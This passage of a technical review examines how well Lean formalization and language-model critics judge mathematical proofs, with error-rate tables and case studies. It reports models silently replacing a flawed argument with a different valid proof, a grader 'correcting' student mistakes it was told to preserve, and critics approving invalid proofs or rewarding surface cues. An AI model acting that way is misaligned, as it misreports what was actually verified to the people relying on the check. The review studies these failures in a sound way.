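for all m and all |z| ≤ 1. Taking f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1 turns this into |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails for every C when z is close enough to 0. The Lean version reproduced the mistake exactly. The judges that called it faithful were right about that, but they did not notice that the claim was false. This was typical of one of the test sets, Beyond Compilation. The numerical check flagged 41 statements there that the dataset labels correct, and all 41 had real defects, but most were false claims in the source.

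A statement that fails numerically is false, so a sound kernel would have rejected every proof of it anyway. The numerical check therefore avoids wasted effort and can prevent false rejections, but it offers little protection against false acceptances, which come from statements that are true but too weak. Mei and Douglas acknowledge that the check commonly misses one such weakening, a Lean statement that covers a smaller domain than the source does. On ProofNet, 85 of the 204 wrong statements failed numerically, so at least two in five of the errors there would have blocked proofs rather than let bad ones through.

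Mei and Douglas report the share of accepted statements that are wrong, which depends on how many wrong statements were in the set. The table converts their counts into rates that don't depend on that number. The first figure in each cell is the share of wrong statements that the method accepted, and the second is the share of correct statements that it flagged.

| Method | Special functions | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
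|---|---|---|---|
| All checks combined | 1.7% / 45.1% | 2.8% / 38.4% | 6.9% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% / 17.6% | 9.4% / 11.4% | 12.7% / 8.0% |
| Opus 4.6 as judge | 24.9% / 12.1% | 22.6% / 3.3% | 21.6% / 0.6% |
| LeanScorer | 3.5% / 54.4% | 6.6% / 31.4% | 8.3% / 27.6% |

LeanScorer is an older method that has a model judge each component of a statement separately. The combined checks let through the fewest wrong statements on every set, but they also raise many false alarms. GPT-5.5 alone has higher balanced accuracy than the combined checks on all three sets, such as 86.4% against 76.6% on special functions. Someone building a library that others will rely on may well prefer the combined checks, since a person can clear a false alarm but may never notice a wrong statement that passed.

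The set of special functions in the table probably favours the team's method, because it comes from their own project and includes past errors and deliberate mutations modelled on them. On Beyond Compilation, experts confirmed defects in 61 of the supposedly correct statements that the method flagged, so many of those alarms were justified. But in 43 of the 61 the fault lay in the source, so those are still false alarms if only faithfulness matters.

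### The right theorem by another route

Even if the formal statement matches the written one exactly, a valid formal proof does not show that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a theorem that needs only school algebra: p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. In a deliberately wrong proof, they factor p as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claim that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since it gives −1 at x = 0 while p(0) = 1, and x − 1 is negative for x < 1. They asked ChatGPT-6 to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. If a pipeline judged the written argument by that Lean proof, it would falsely accept the argument.

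The same thing happened with a correct proof. For a real symmetric matrix A, the trace of A² is at least 0. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal and obtains a sum of squared eigenvalues. In its Lean code, ChatGPT-6 skipped the change of basis and used symmetry to write the trace as the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Accepting the written proof would be right, but the Lean code would support that decision only by showing that the theorem is true.

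From examples like these Bastounis and colleagues build a general argument:

1. "Autoformalization" covers two different tasks. In one, a model starts from a faithful formal statement and a written proof, and succeeds when it has any Lean proof of the statement. In the other, it must translate every definition, statement and proof with the meaning intact.
2. A model doing the easier task revises its code until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in this loop compares the result with the written reasoning, and if that reasoning is wrong, the model has to find a different proof to succeed.
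3. A compiled proof therefore shows that the theorem is true and leaves open whether the written proof is valid. Only the harder task could settle that.
4. No program can perform the harder task reliably on every text.
5. Papers with Lean proofs therefore need the same peer review as other papers.

The first three steps are convincing, and the polynomial example is enough to establish the third. The conclusion is slightly too strong. If the formal statement is right, a referee no longer has to wonder whether the main theorem is true, and can concentrate on the argument and the intermediate results. Someone still has to read those, because mathematicians reuse lemmas and methods. Bastounis and colleagues point out that much of the interest in the Riemann hypothesis came from the hope that its proof would contain ideas useful elsewhere.

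Translating the Lean proof back into English does not avoid the problem either, because someone would still have to confirm that the back-translation is accurate and that its reasoning matches the original written proof.

One way to test the argument is to give each written step its own formal statement, much as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did when they paired prose steps with Lean steps. In the divisibility example, a→b would then be a separate theorem, and no proof of it would compile. The test then depends on whether each formal statement matches its written step, and each can fail to match in the ways described above.

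### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asked whether their smooth solutions can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, found by 10,000 AI agents, that these solutions can break down. It also announced a Lean check, which Quanta Magazine reported gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Scientific American wrote that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness". That is a fair description of the theorem's standing, but Bastounis and colleagues ask whether it also holds for the written proof. They found two places where the Lean code departs from the paper.

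One is a lemma about undoing a derivative N taken along a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the result N⁻¹F by the first m + 4 derivatives of the input F. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5 derivatives of F. The difference comes from how each proof makes an infinite sum converge. Undoing the derivative can multiply the part of F with frequency k by as much as a constant times 1 + |k|. The paper uses four extra derivatives, which supply a factor of (1 + |k|)⁻⁴. After the multiplication, a factor of (1 + |k|)⁻³ is left, which is just enough for the sum to converge in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses one extra derivative to cancel the growth and four more to make the sum converge.

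The other is a bound on a pressure term, used to show that two solutions with the same data must be equal. The paper's bound involves only the size of the difference between the two velocities within a region. The Lean bound also involves the size of that difference's gradient, and the paper's version does not follow simply from it. The paper cites a known theorem about certain integral operators on L³ᐟ², whereas the Lean proof works in L², where the corresponding fact is easy to prove, but needs an extra derivative as a result. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time and the paper's holds only at almost every time.

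The two examples show that these bounds, as the paper states them, are supported only by the paper's own arguments. Neither example shows an error in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The examples also don't show how common such departures are. The team checked the examples by hand, which they describe as very time-consuming, and used ChatGPT-6 with a prompt that already expressed concern about the translation. They expect the Lean version of OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations to contain substantial mistranslations too, but have made only a preliminary examination of it.

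"Mistranslation" may also be too harsh a word. OpenAI describes its *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository as formalizing the papers' results, which need not mean including every lemma or following the same proofs. On that reading, OpenAI delivered what it promised, and readers who took the code as a check of the written argument would be mistaken.

Even if a formal statement matches a paper perfectly, people may still disagree about whether the paper answered the question they cared about. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through "a controversial loophole".

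### Can a program guarantee a faithful translation?

The harder task has gone badly at least once. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the translations. Meta's paper reported that 56% of one book's target statements had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find an accurate one. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry book the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These are individual users' comments on single books, so they don't give an error rate for the library. But Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI models, and the check evidently missed many errors.

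The argument that no program can do the task perfectly starts with an imaginary textbook. Take a polynomial p in n and at least nine other unknowns, with whole-number coefficients. Let N be the least natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(N + 1). The textbook then includes the remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

If N exists, this is trivial. But if the equation has a solution for every n, N does not exist and the sentence refers to nothing. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must then refuse to translate the sentence, so it has to determine whether N exists. They prove that no program can do this for every polynomial.

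The proof uses a classic result that for any computer program, there is a polynomial equation in nine unknowns that has a whole-number solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program stops on a given input (the halting problem), and even an imaginary device that did so could not decide in general whether N exists. The team adds more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N to get problems at every higher level of a standard scale of difficulty.

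Trying translations until one compiles doesn't solve this problem. In Lean, `sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. In a simplified example with p = x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation p = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. A translation that uses `sInf` nevertheless sets N = 0 and r = 1, and the identity compiles.

We can infer very little from this theorem about the errors that translators make in practice. It rules out a program that is right about every polynomial, but it does not determine how often a program will be wrong about the texts mathematicians write, where an author who defines a least number has usually shown that there is one. Similarly, no program can decide in general whether a Lean statement has a proof, yet AI systems have proved a great many of them. The theorem also applies equally to every translator,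 so it cannot explain why the two-answer test exposed about three times as large a share of the open-weight models' statements as of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A translator also probably doesn't have to settle whether N exists. A person can translate "the present king of France is bald" into German without knowing whether France has a king. The equivalent in Lean would be to require a proof that a suitable n exists before defining N, and to leave that proof as a visible `sorry` when the source doesn't supply it. The reader would then see what the textbook assumed without proof, and the trick with `sInf` would not work.

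Finally, the theorem is about a translator that must always either translate or declare translation impossible. Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy translator would often have to report that it cannot decide. Such a translator could in principle avoid every unfaithful translation by leaving doubtful cases unresolved, so the theorem limits its coverage but puts no lower bound on the false acceptance rate.

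## When formal checking fails a valid proof

A translator that leaves doubtful passages unresolved avoids false acceptances, but it also keeps some valid proofs from passing. Translation and proof search, the stages before the kernel's check, often fail even when the proof is correct.

### Where valid proofs get lost

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, had one model solve competition problems and another try to confirm the answers in Lean. One problem asks for the value of

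cos(2π/15) · cos(4π/15) · cos(8π/15) · cos(16π/15),

which is 1/16. The first model got this answer in 84% of its attempts. The second model wrote Lean statements for 1/16 and two rival answers, but none of them passed Lean's type check, so the search for a proof never began. Yet a correct statement is short:

```lean
open Real in
example : cos (2*π/15) * cos (4*π/15) * cos (8*π/15) * cos (16*π/15)
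    = 1/16 := sorry
```

The proof is also short. It multiplies the product by sin(2π/15) and uses the identity 2 sin x cos x = sin 2x four times. Lean could have checked this answer, and the pipeline failed to verify it only because the second model wrote bad code.

Valid proofs can fail at five stages:

| Stage | How a valid proof can fail there |
|---|---|
| Translation | The model writes no usable Lean, or turns a true claim into a false one |
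| Type-checking | Lean cannot tell what kind of object a symbol stands for, or the kinds don't fit together |
| Library | Mathlib lacks a definition or theorem that the proof relies on |
| Proof search | The prover tries the wrong methods or runs out of time |
| Assembly | Every step passes, but the prover cannot combine the steps into the theorem |

Translation can make a true claim false in ways that are easy to overlook. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 7/2 equals 3 and (7/2) · 2 = 7 is false. Bourigault and colleagues told their model never to use natural numbers for division.

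Type-checking can fail when mathematicians leave things unsaid. *LeanSide* (Guo, Patel et al., 2026) describes a system that checks undergraduates' linear algebra proofs. If a student writes P = UΣV, a way of factoring a matrix, without saying that the letters stand for matrices, the system might treat them as ordinary numbers. But a type error can also point to a real mistake. One student squared a matrix with m rows and n columns, which makes sense only if m = n. The system reported this error, which the expert graders had overlooked.

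Missing library material matters most for research mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that a written proof can build on centuries of published work, whereas a formalization starts from the tiny fraction of it that people have already formalized. Missing material can also matter for homework. Some steps that LeanSide failed were direct applications of theorems from class that were missing from both Mathlib and LeanSide's own library.

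Bourigault and colleagues recorded how far each answer got when each of three models did the translation. They used the solving model's most frequent answers, up to four per problem.

| Furthest point reached | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable Lean statement | 741 | 656 | 651 |
| Statement fails the type check | 251 | 40 | 59 |
| Statement type-checks, no proof found | 271 | 191 | 323 |
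| Search ran out of time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof found | 140 | 493 | 347 |

With the Qwen model, 71% of the answers never became a Lean statement that type-checks. That share falls to about half with the two Goedel models, which specialize in Lean proofs. In the search stage, the pipeline runs a fixed set of Lean tactics on every statement. These tactics proved fewer of the larger Goedel model's statements than of the smaller one's. The 20-second time limit on each script made no difference.

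Most of the losses in these counts came before any attempt at a proof. The counts are not false rejection rates, because at most one answer per problem is right and the wrong ones should remain unproved.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built an earlier system, *Safe*, that sorted each step of a model's solution into one of four states: no check needed, failed translation, translated and proved, or translated but not proved. They noted that a correct step can end up in the last group because its translation is wrong and therefore unprovable, or because the prover gives up too early. With up to 16 attempts per statement, their prover proved 81.2% of 30,809 statements made from single steps. The other 18.8% include both kinds of failure as well as steps that really were wrong. Because a missing proof didn't establish that a step was wrong, they trained a small neural network to estimate from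 the whole sequence of states whether the solution was right.

### Refuted or only unresolved

To refute a statement in Lean, someone has to prove its negation. For example, the claim that every number divisible by 4 is divisible by 8 is easy to refute because 4 is a counterexample, which Lean can confirm at once. If a prover merely fails to find a proof of a claim, it remains unresolved.

Many pipelines never search for refutations. Bourigault and colleagues allow for them in their method but do not use them, and LeanSide shows an error message whenever its prover fails to find a proof. These messages misled some students. When they listed a correct textbook fact that was irrelevant to the problem, LeanSide could mark it unverified, and they took the fact to be false. Another student submitted the same partial proof twice. The first time, LeanSide failed to complete the proof and returned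 a confusing error. The second time, it completed the proof and gave a useful hint, which shows that the first error was not a refutation.

Even a refutation may not apply to the written proof, because the formal statement can differ from the written one. For example, Lean can refute the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, but the theorem itself is true. A refutation therefore needs the same check for faithfulness as a proof does. Refuting the theorem itself shows that every written proof of it is invalid. If the theorem is true but the argument is flawed, the pipeline can refute the argument only by checking its individual steps.

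The treatment of unresolved proofs can change the error rates enormously. Suppose a pipeline receives 100 valid and 100 invalid proofs, with these invented results:

| | Passed | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 60 | 2 | 38 |
| Invalid proofs | 3 | 27 | 70 |

The same results then give three different pairs of error rates:

| Treatment of unresolved proofs | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
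|---|---|---|
| Count them as rejections | 40% | 3% |
| Count them as acceptances | 2% | 73% |
| Leave them out | 3.2% | 10% |

Leaving them out cuts the false rejection rate to 2/62 but more than triples the false acceptance rate, to 3/30, because 70 invalid proofs drop out of the denominator. Coverage is then 92 of 200 proofs, or 46%.

How to count unresolved proofs depends on what happens to them. If a journal sends them back, they are rejections. If a referee reads them, it makes sense to leave them out and report the coverage, meaning the share of proofs that were resolved. Counting them as acceptances suits a filter that discards only proofs it can refute.

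Coverage and false rejection are closely linked. Let c be the share of valid proofs that the pipeline resolves, and R the false rejection rate among those. If unresolved proofs count as rejections, the overall false rejection rate is

1 − c(1 − R).

When a pipeline never refutes anything, R is 0 and the false rejection rate is 1 − c, so every false rejection is a gap in coverage.

### Lean as a judge of final answers

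Bourigault and colleagues measured how much coverage depends on the translator. They started from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and kept the 378 whose answers a program could compare. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The pipeline grouped solutions by final answer, tried to prove the most common answers in Lean, and chose the most common one that it proved. It did not check the solutions' reasoning, so the results concern final answers rather than whole proofs.

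The pipeline proved at least one answer for 28% of the problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as translator and for 79% with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B as translator. With either translator, the chosen answer was right for 86% of the problems that had a proof.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the false rejection rate. The most common answer was right for about 344 of the 378 problems (91%). The chosen answer was right for about 90 problems with the first translator and 257 with the second. Rejecting every answer without a proof would therefore lose about three quarters of the right answers with the first translator and one quarter with the second. The problems, solutions and Lean tactics were the same in both runs.

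Some of the gain in coverage is illusory, however. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's 493 proved answers belong to only 299 problems. Each problem has one right answer, so at least 194 of the 493 are wrong, unless the software sometimes counted two forms of one answer separately. The same subtraction for the first translator gives at least 35 wrong answers out of 140. Since the kernel is sound, the Lean statements for most of these wrong answers presumably did not match the problems.

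An audit of the first translator's output also supports this. A program sorted its 314 proofs by type, and one person then examined a sample of 45 items from the run. True calculations, which made up 40% of the proofs, were faithful in all six cases examined. Another 33% stated some true side fact, and none of the six examined was faithful. For a problem whose answer is 129, for example, the Lean statement was only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. A further 23% were identities such as 16 = 16, which are true regardless of the problem. Bourigault and colleagues weighted each type by its frequency and estimate that about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. That estimate is shaky because it depends heavily on two groups of six.

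The audit's standard of faithfulness was also generous. For a problem about finding the 2003rd odd number, its example of a faithful statement is 2 · 2003 − 1 = 4005. This checks the arithmetic, but the model had already done the mathematical part by working out that the nth odd number is 2n − 1.

#### The coverage cliff

Bourigault and colleagues also computed each problem's "proved coverage", the share of its 32 solutions whose answer had a Lean proof. Unlike coverage as defined earlier, this measure ignores refutations and describes a single problem. With the first translator, the chosen answer was right for 96% of the 85 problems with proved coverage of at least 75%, but for only 20% of the 283 problems with proved coverage below 25%.

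The 20% is based on only about ten of those 283 problems, because the rest had no proof. The chosen answer was right for two of them, and a 95% confidence interval for two out of ten runs from about 3% to 56%. The drop is still real, but its size is uncertain.

It also has a simple explanation. When proved coverage is low, few solutions gave the proved answer, and such answers are usually wrong. One problem asks for the side length of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the parabola x² = 8y, with one corner at the parabola's lowest point. Most solutions (88%) gave the correct answer, 16√3, but the Lean statement for it failed the type check. One solution out of 32 gave 16, and the pipeline "proved" that answer by showing only that 16 = 16.

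Proposition 1 in the paper generalizes this case. Suppose Lean has proved one answer and reached no result on a rival. Lean's record would look the same whether the proved answer or the rival is right. A program choosing between them using only this record will pick the same answer in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them. To rule out the rival, it needs a result about the rival, outside information or an extra assumption. Otherwise it has to abstain.

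A proof that the side is 16 rules out 16√3 if the Lean statement is faithful to the problem. The record doesn't show whether it is, so 16√3 remains possible without contradicting soundness. The proposition is therefore mainly a result about faithfulness, and it would be much weaker if a person had checked the statement.

#### A guarantee for some of the answers

Bourigault and colleagues cannot rule out rivals one by one, so they look for a rule that limits the error rate on average. For example, a rule might accept an answer only if proved coverage is at least 50%. They want to be 95% sure that at most 15% of accepted answers are wrong, and they test rules on 151 problems with known answers.

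The strict version of the method tries 125 rules on the same problems. One of them could easily look good by luck, so the method allows each rule only a 0.05/125 chance of passing wrongly. To meet that standard, a rule must accept at least 49 answers without error, because 0.85⁴⁹ is just below 0.05/125. With the first translator, only about 42 of the 151 problems have any proof, so a rule could hardly ever qualify, and none did in 20 random splits of the data. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a rule qualified in 17 of the 20 splits and accepted about 48% of the test problems, with 98% accuracy.

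A more lenient version uses separate problems to pick one rule, then tests only that rule. It needs only 19 answers without an error, and it succeeded in 12 splits with the first translator and all 20 with the second.

So better coverage made the guarantee possible. Lean may not have been needed, though, since accepting an answer whenever enough of the 32 solutions agreed gave 97% accuracy on 89% of the problems.

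The losses also varied by difficulty and subject. With the first translator, average proved coverage fell from 44% on the easiest problems to 16% on the hardest. It was 31% in number theory and 5% in calculus and analysis, though the latter had only 23 problems. A false rejection rate measured on one mix of problems may therefore be badly wrong for another. All of these models are also small. The 28% came from a 7-billion-parameter translator and a fixed list of tactics, and leading systems in late 2026 can do far more.

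### LeanSide: 137 student proofs

LeanSide judges whole written proofs, so its error rates are more relevant here. A model splits a student's proof into the smallest steps it can find and turns each step into a Lean lemma with `sorry` in place of a proof. A prover then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof, using Lean's error messages to revise failed attempts. If the prover succeeds on every lemma, the system tries to derive the theorem from them. Because students were waiting for the results, Guo and colleagues used fast models with limited reasoning ability and gave them a library of small lemmas based on the expected solutions.

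Guo and colleagues collected 137 proofs, many of them successive drafts, in sessions with 23 students. Experts judged that 56 were correct, 57 had at least one wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. LeanSide rejected 15 of the 56 correct proofs, a false rejection rate of 27%. It marked 11 of them as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. The team describes the rate at which LeanSide passed the 81 wrong or incomplete proofs as very low.

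Errors on correct steps had two main causes. Some students used an uncommon strategy or added a true but irrelevant fact, and the library had no lemma for it. Others did not declare the types or dimensions of their variables. Guo and colleagues expect better models to reduce both problems.

The four proofs that LeanSide called incomplete failed later, at assembly. By design, the system does not pass a proof if it had to use more than two lemmas from the grading rubric to complete it, since the student is supposed to supply those. This guards against passing a proof with large gaps, but it may also fail a terse proof that a human grader would accept.

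In a related test, Mehta, Lu and colleagues measured how closely formal proofs follow the students' own (*Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*). They took 100 homework proofs from the same course and had a model match the students' steps with the Lean code. Lean lemmas captured 72% of what the students had written, and 21% of the lemmas matched nothing in the students' proofs. At the finest level of detail, only 10% of the Lean steps corresponded to anything a student wrote. Most of a formal proof is detail that the author left out, and the prover can fail at any of it.

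#### Wrong steps that LeanSide corrected

Guo and colleagues also had the experts judge every step. They found 1,038 correct steps, 117 wrong ones and 4 too ambiguous to judge. LeanSide translated 18 of the correct steps unfaithfully. It failed 40 (4%) of the remaining 1,020.

Translation was worse for wrong steps, with 22 of the 117 translated unfaithfully. Most often, in 12 cases, LeanSide silently corrected the student's mistake. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and so multiply two matrices with incompatible dimensions. The formula would not type-check, and the model would revise it until it did. This removed the mistake, although the model had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

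These corrections can raise the false acceptance rate, because passing a corrected version of a wrong step is still a false acceptance. Guo and colleagues measure accuracy only on faithful translations, where LeanSide passed one wrong step out of 95. It had mistaken that step for a restatement of a known fact and so did not check it. If all 12 corrected steps passed, the rate would be 13/117, or 11%. If all 22 unfaithfully translated steps passed, it would be 23/117, or 20%. Some certainly passed, because in 11 revisions students discovered their mistake by noticing that the statement LeanSide had verified differed from what they had written.

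The experts' standard also affects these rates. They judged steps against the course rubric and could mark a mathematically valid step wrong if its level of detail did not match the rubric.

The students were surprisingly good at recognizing LeanSide's mistakes. When the experts thought a piece of feedback was inaccurate, the students agreed 99% of the time. One student explained that it is much easier to tell whether a single step is right than whether a whole proof is. A false rejection does little harm when the reader can judge the step, but it would do more if the step were too hard for them.

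### How errors on single steps add up

The experts counted 1,159 steps in the 137 proofs, or about 8.5 per proof. If LeanSide failed each correct step with probability 0.04, independently of the others, a correct proof with eight steps would lose at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.96⁸ ≈ 0.28.

This is almost exactly the observed false rejection rate of 27%, but the match is partly a coincidence. In 4 of the 15 rejected proofs, LeanSide passed every step but failed to complete the whole proof. The fair comparison uses only the 11 proofs it marked as containing an error, which gives a rate of 20%.

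That is lower than 28%, though chance alone would produce a result this low about one time in ten. The errors may also cluster. If a student uses an unusual method or forgets to declare a matrix, several steps of the same proof can fail. The 40 failed steps would then be spread over fewer proofs than if the errors were independent.

For longer proofs, even a small error rate per step becomes a serious problem. With independent errors of 4%, the share of valid proofs that fail grows quickly:

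| Steps in the proof | Valid proofs that fail |
|---|---|
| 8 | 28% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 98% |

To keep false rejections below 10% for 100-step proofs, a pipeline could fail only about one correct step in 950. Liu and colleagues' prover, which proved 81.2% of statements, would pass every step of an eight-step solution only about 19% of the time. Some of the statements it failed to prove were false, however, so this figure may be too low for correct solutions.

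Retrying helps when failures are random. If a second attempt at a step also fails 4% of the time, independently of the first, then both fail 0.16% of the time, and only about 15% of valid 100-step proofs would be rejected. But if the library lacks a lemma and the prover cannot work it out, retrying doesn't help, and someone has to add the missing mathematics.

### What is impossible and what is expensive

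Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote that Lean usually can't handle some proof steps, for example in geometry and combinatorics. Some Lean users, by contrast, believe that a proof must be wrong if it cannot be formalized.

The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that large areas of correct mathematics cannot be formalized. Dozens of AI agents working under one researcher formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic, people had expected this to take years. In October, Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents directed by its staff had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof takes up between 10,000 and 15,000 journal pages, in 24 days. Readers still have to check the definitions behind the statement. The agents in both projects had to build a great deal of mathematics that Mathlib lacked, so gaps in the library added work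 but did not prevent formalization.

Even the 2025 evidence was weaker than it looked, because Liu and colleagues' own prover found proofs for 81% of the combinatorics statements and 72% of the geometry statements in their collection. Lean could therefore express at least those steps.

In principle, Lean can formalize any proof that mathematicians could carry out from the ZFC axioms, since its logic is at least as strong as ZFC. A proof that needs stronger axioms can state them as hypotheses. But no program can decide in general which Lean statements have proofs, so any pipeline that always finishes and never passes an unprovable statement will leave some provable statements unresolved, though not necessarily ones that anyone cares about.

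If an argument is too vague to determine what the author meant, a translator has to choose a meaning, and more computing power won't show whether the choice was correct. If the proof then fails the check, the rejection may be correct, because a proof with gaps that a trained reader cannot fill is not valid.

A pipeline's failure to formalize a proof is poor evidence that the proof is wrong. The cosine problem failed even though it needed only a short statement and a familiar identity. The saying that an unformalizable proof must be wrong is roughly right only for proofs that cannot be formalized even in principle.

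The two large formalizations don't give a false rejection rate either. Each team chose a famous theorem that mathematicians already believed, then devoted large resources to it. Failed projects get less publicity. The agents could also repair the mathematics, and Axiom's project exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

Progress on proof search seems broad, though. By September 2026, the AI formalization leaderboard run by Lean's developers listed Axiom's prover as having solved 264 problems from a hard benchmark. The problems are already stated in Lean, so the score doesn't measure translation into Lean.

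The time spent on each proof therefore explains much of the difference between these successes and the rates that Bourigault and Guo measured. The run with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B took about five and a half hours on one graphics processor for all 378 problems, or less than a minute each. LeanSide had to answer while a student waited. Neither could spend days building missing theory for a single proof, as the agents did for Fermat's Last Theorem. A valid proof that fails in a minute might well pass with that much work.

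## When critics pass flawed proofs

A language-model critic reads the proof as written, without translating it into a formal language or searching a library, so it can return a verdict on almost any proof. But nothing forces it to check every step. Many critics err mostly by passing invalid proofs, whereas the formal pipeline errs mostly by failing valid ones.

### A flawed proof that GPT-5 approved

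Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for which positive integers k the number

(1/(n + 1)) · Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(n, i)ᵏ

is whole for every positive integer n. Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The answer is every even k. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS attempt the problem and GPT-5 judge the results. One attempt showed correctly that odd k fail. For even k it argued as follows, in condensed form:

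> Consider tables of 0s and 1s with n rows and k columns in which every column has the same number of 1s. If that number is i, there are C(n, i) ways to fill each column, so there are Σ C(n, i)ᵏ tables in all. Take a regular polygon with n + 1 numbered corners. Put a star on one corner and the rows of a table, in order, on the others. Rotating the polygon gives another polygon of the same kind, and only a full turn brings the star back to its place, so the polygons fall into groups of n + 1. Hence n + 1 divides the number of polygons. Reading the rows clockwise from the star turns a polygon into a table, and the reverse step turns the table back into the polygon. So there are as many tables as polygons, and n + 1 divides Σ C(n, i)ᵏ.

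The last paragraph is wrong. The star can be on any of the n + 1 corners, and all n + 1 of those polygons give the same table. There are therefore n + 1 times as many polygons as tables, so n + 1 divides the number of polygons, but this doesn't show that it divides the number of tables. The argument never uses the assumption that k is even, so if it were valid, it would also work for k = 1 and n = 2. In that case there are 4 tables and 12 polygons, and 3 divides 12 but not 4.

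GPT-5 passed the proof, citing "a clean combinatorial construction" and adding, "The bijection and counting are clear, and the conclusion matches the ground truth." The bijection, a one-to-one matching, is the step that fails. The remark about the ground truth suggests that GPT-5 was given the correct answer, which may have made the argument look better than it was.

### Why bad proofs look good

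The false matching is a specific, plausible claim surrounded by true ones, so a reader who doesn't try an example has little reason to question it. In *QEDBENCH*, experts found many near misses of this kind in analysis, where a proof had a sound structure but confused, say, pointwise convergence with uniform convergence. (A sequence of functions converges pointwise if its values converge at each point, and uniformly if they do so everywhere at a common rate.) The critics' scores were most inflated in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's scores exceeded the experts' by an average of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Combinatorial proofs often depend on matchings like the one above and may contain little algebra for a critic to recompute.

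Skipped cases are also easy to miss. One theorem in the test set of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues states that among any 1,985 distinct natural numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four distinct numbers whose product is a fourth power. The proof pairs up numbers whose product is a square, then counts the square roots of these products as if they were all different. But 1 · 16 and 2 · 8 both equal 4². Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues place the fault one step earlier, in an induction that the proof only sketches. Either way, the gap is small. Two pairs with the same root s multiply to s⁴, as the theorem requires, so a generous grader might accept the omission, and some of what counts as leniency is disagreement about how much a proof may leave out.

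Accepting a proof that stops before its conclusion is harder to excuse. Another proof in the same set had to produce two distinct numbers at which a sum of quadratics is zero. It derived a useful inequality but ended at step 19, which only defined S as the sum of some coefficients. Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted all nineteen steps. Each critic had to label the steps one by one, and the missing ending left no false step to label. Completing the square would also have finished this proof in a few lines, and a critic that sees how to finish may fill in the ending without noticing that it is missing.

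Some critics also seem to reward polished writing, which is a poor guide to validity. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, found that models often write elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they fail to solve a problem. In *QEDBENCH*, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave higher scores to proofs with denser LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. However, the correlations were only about 0.16, accounting for roughly 3% of the variation in scores, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such effect.

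Mahdavi and colleagues tested a rule that judges proofs only by surface features. It calls a proof right only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains a line of three dashes. On one public test set, this rule was 65% accurate, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule works because models are bad at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes. A critic could therefore get a respectable score on that test without following the mathematics, though this doesn't prove that any critic uses such cues.

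#### Telling the critic to be strict

The critic's instructions make a large difference. Mahdavi and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, three different prompts and took the majority of five verdicts on each of 429 competition proofs. The proofs came from ProofBench, a dataset that Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, and a proof counted as valid if experts gave it at least 6 points out of 7. The team reports precision (the share of passed proofs that are valid) and recall (the share of valid proofs that pass). Its accuracy figures for another critic imply that about 22% of the proofs were valid, which is enough to work out both error rates:

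| Instruction to the critic | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Review each step in turn | 48% | 13% |
| Pass a proof worth at least 5 points out of 7 | 40% | 9% |
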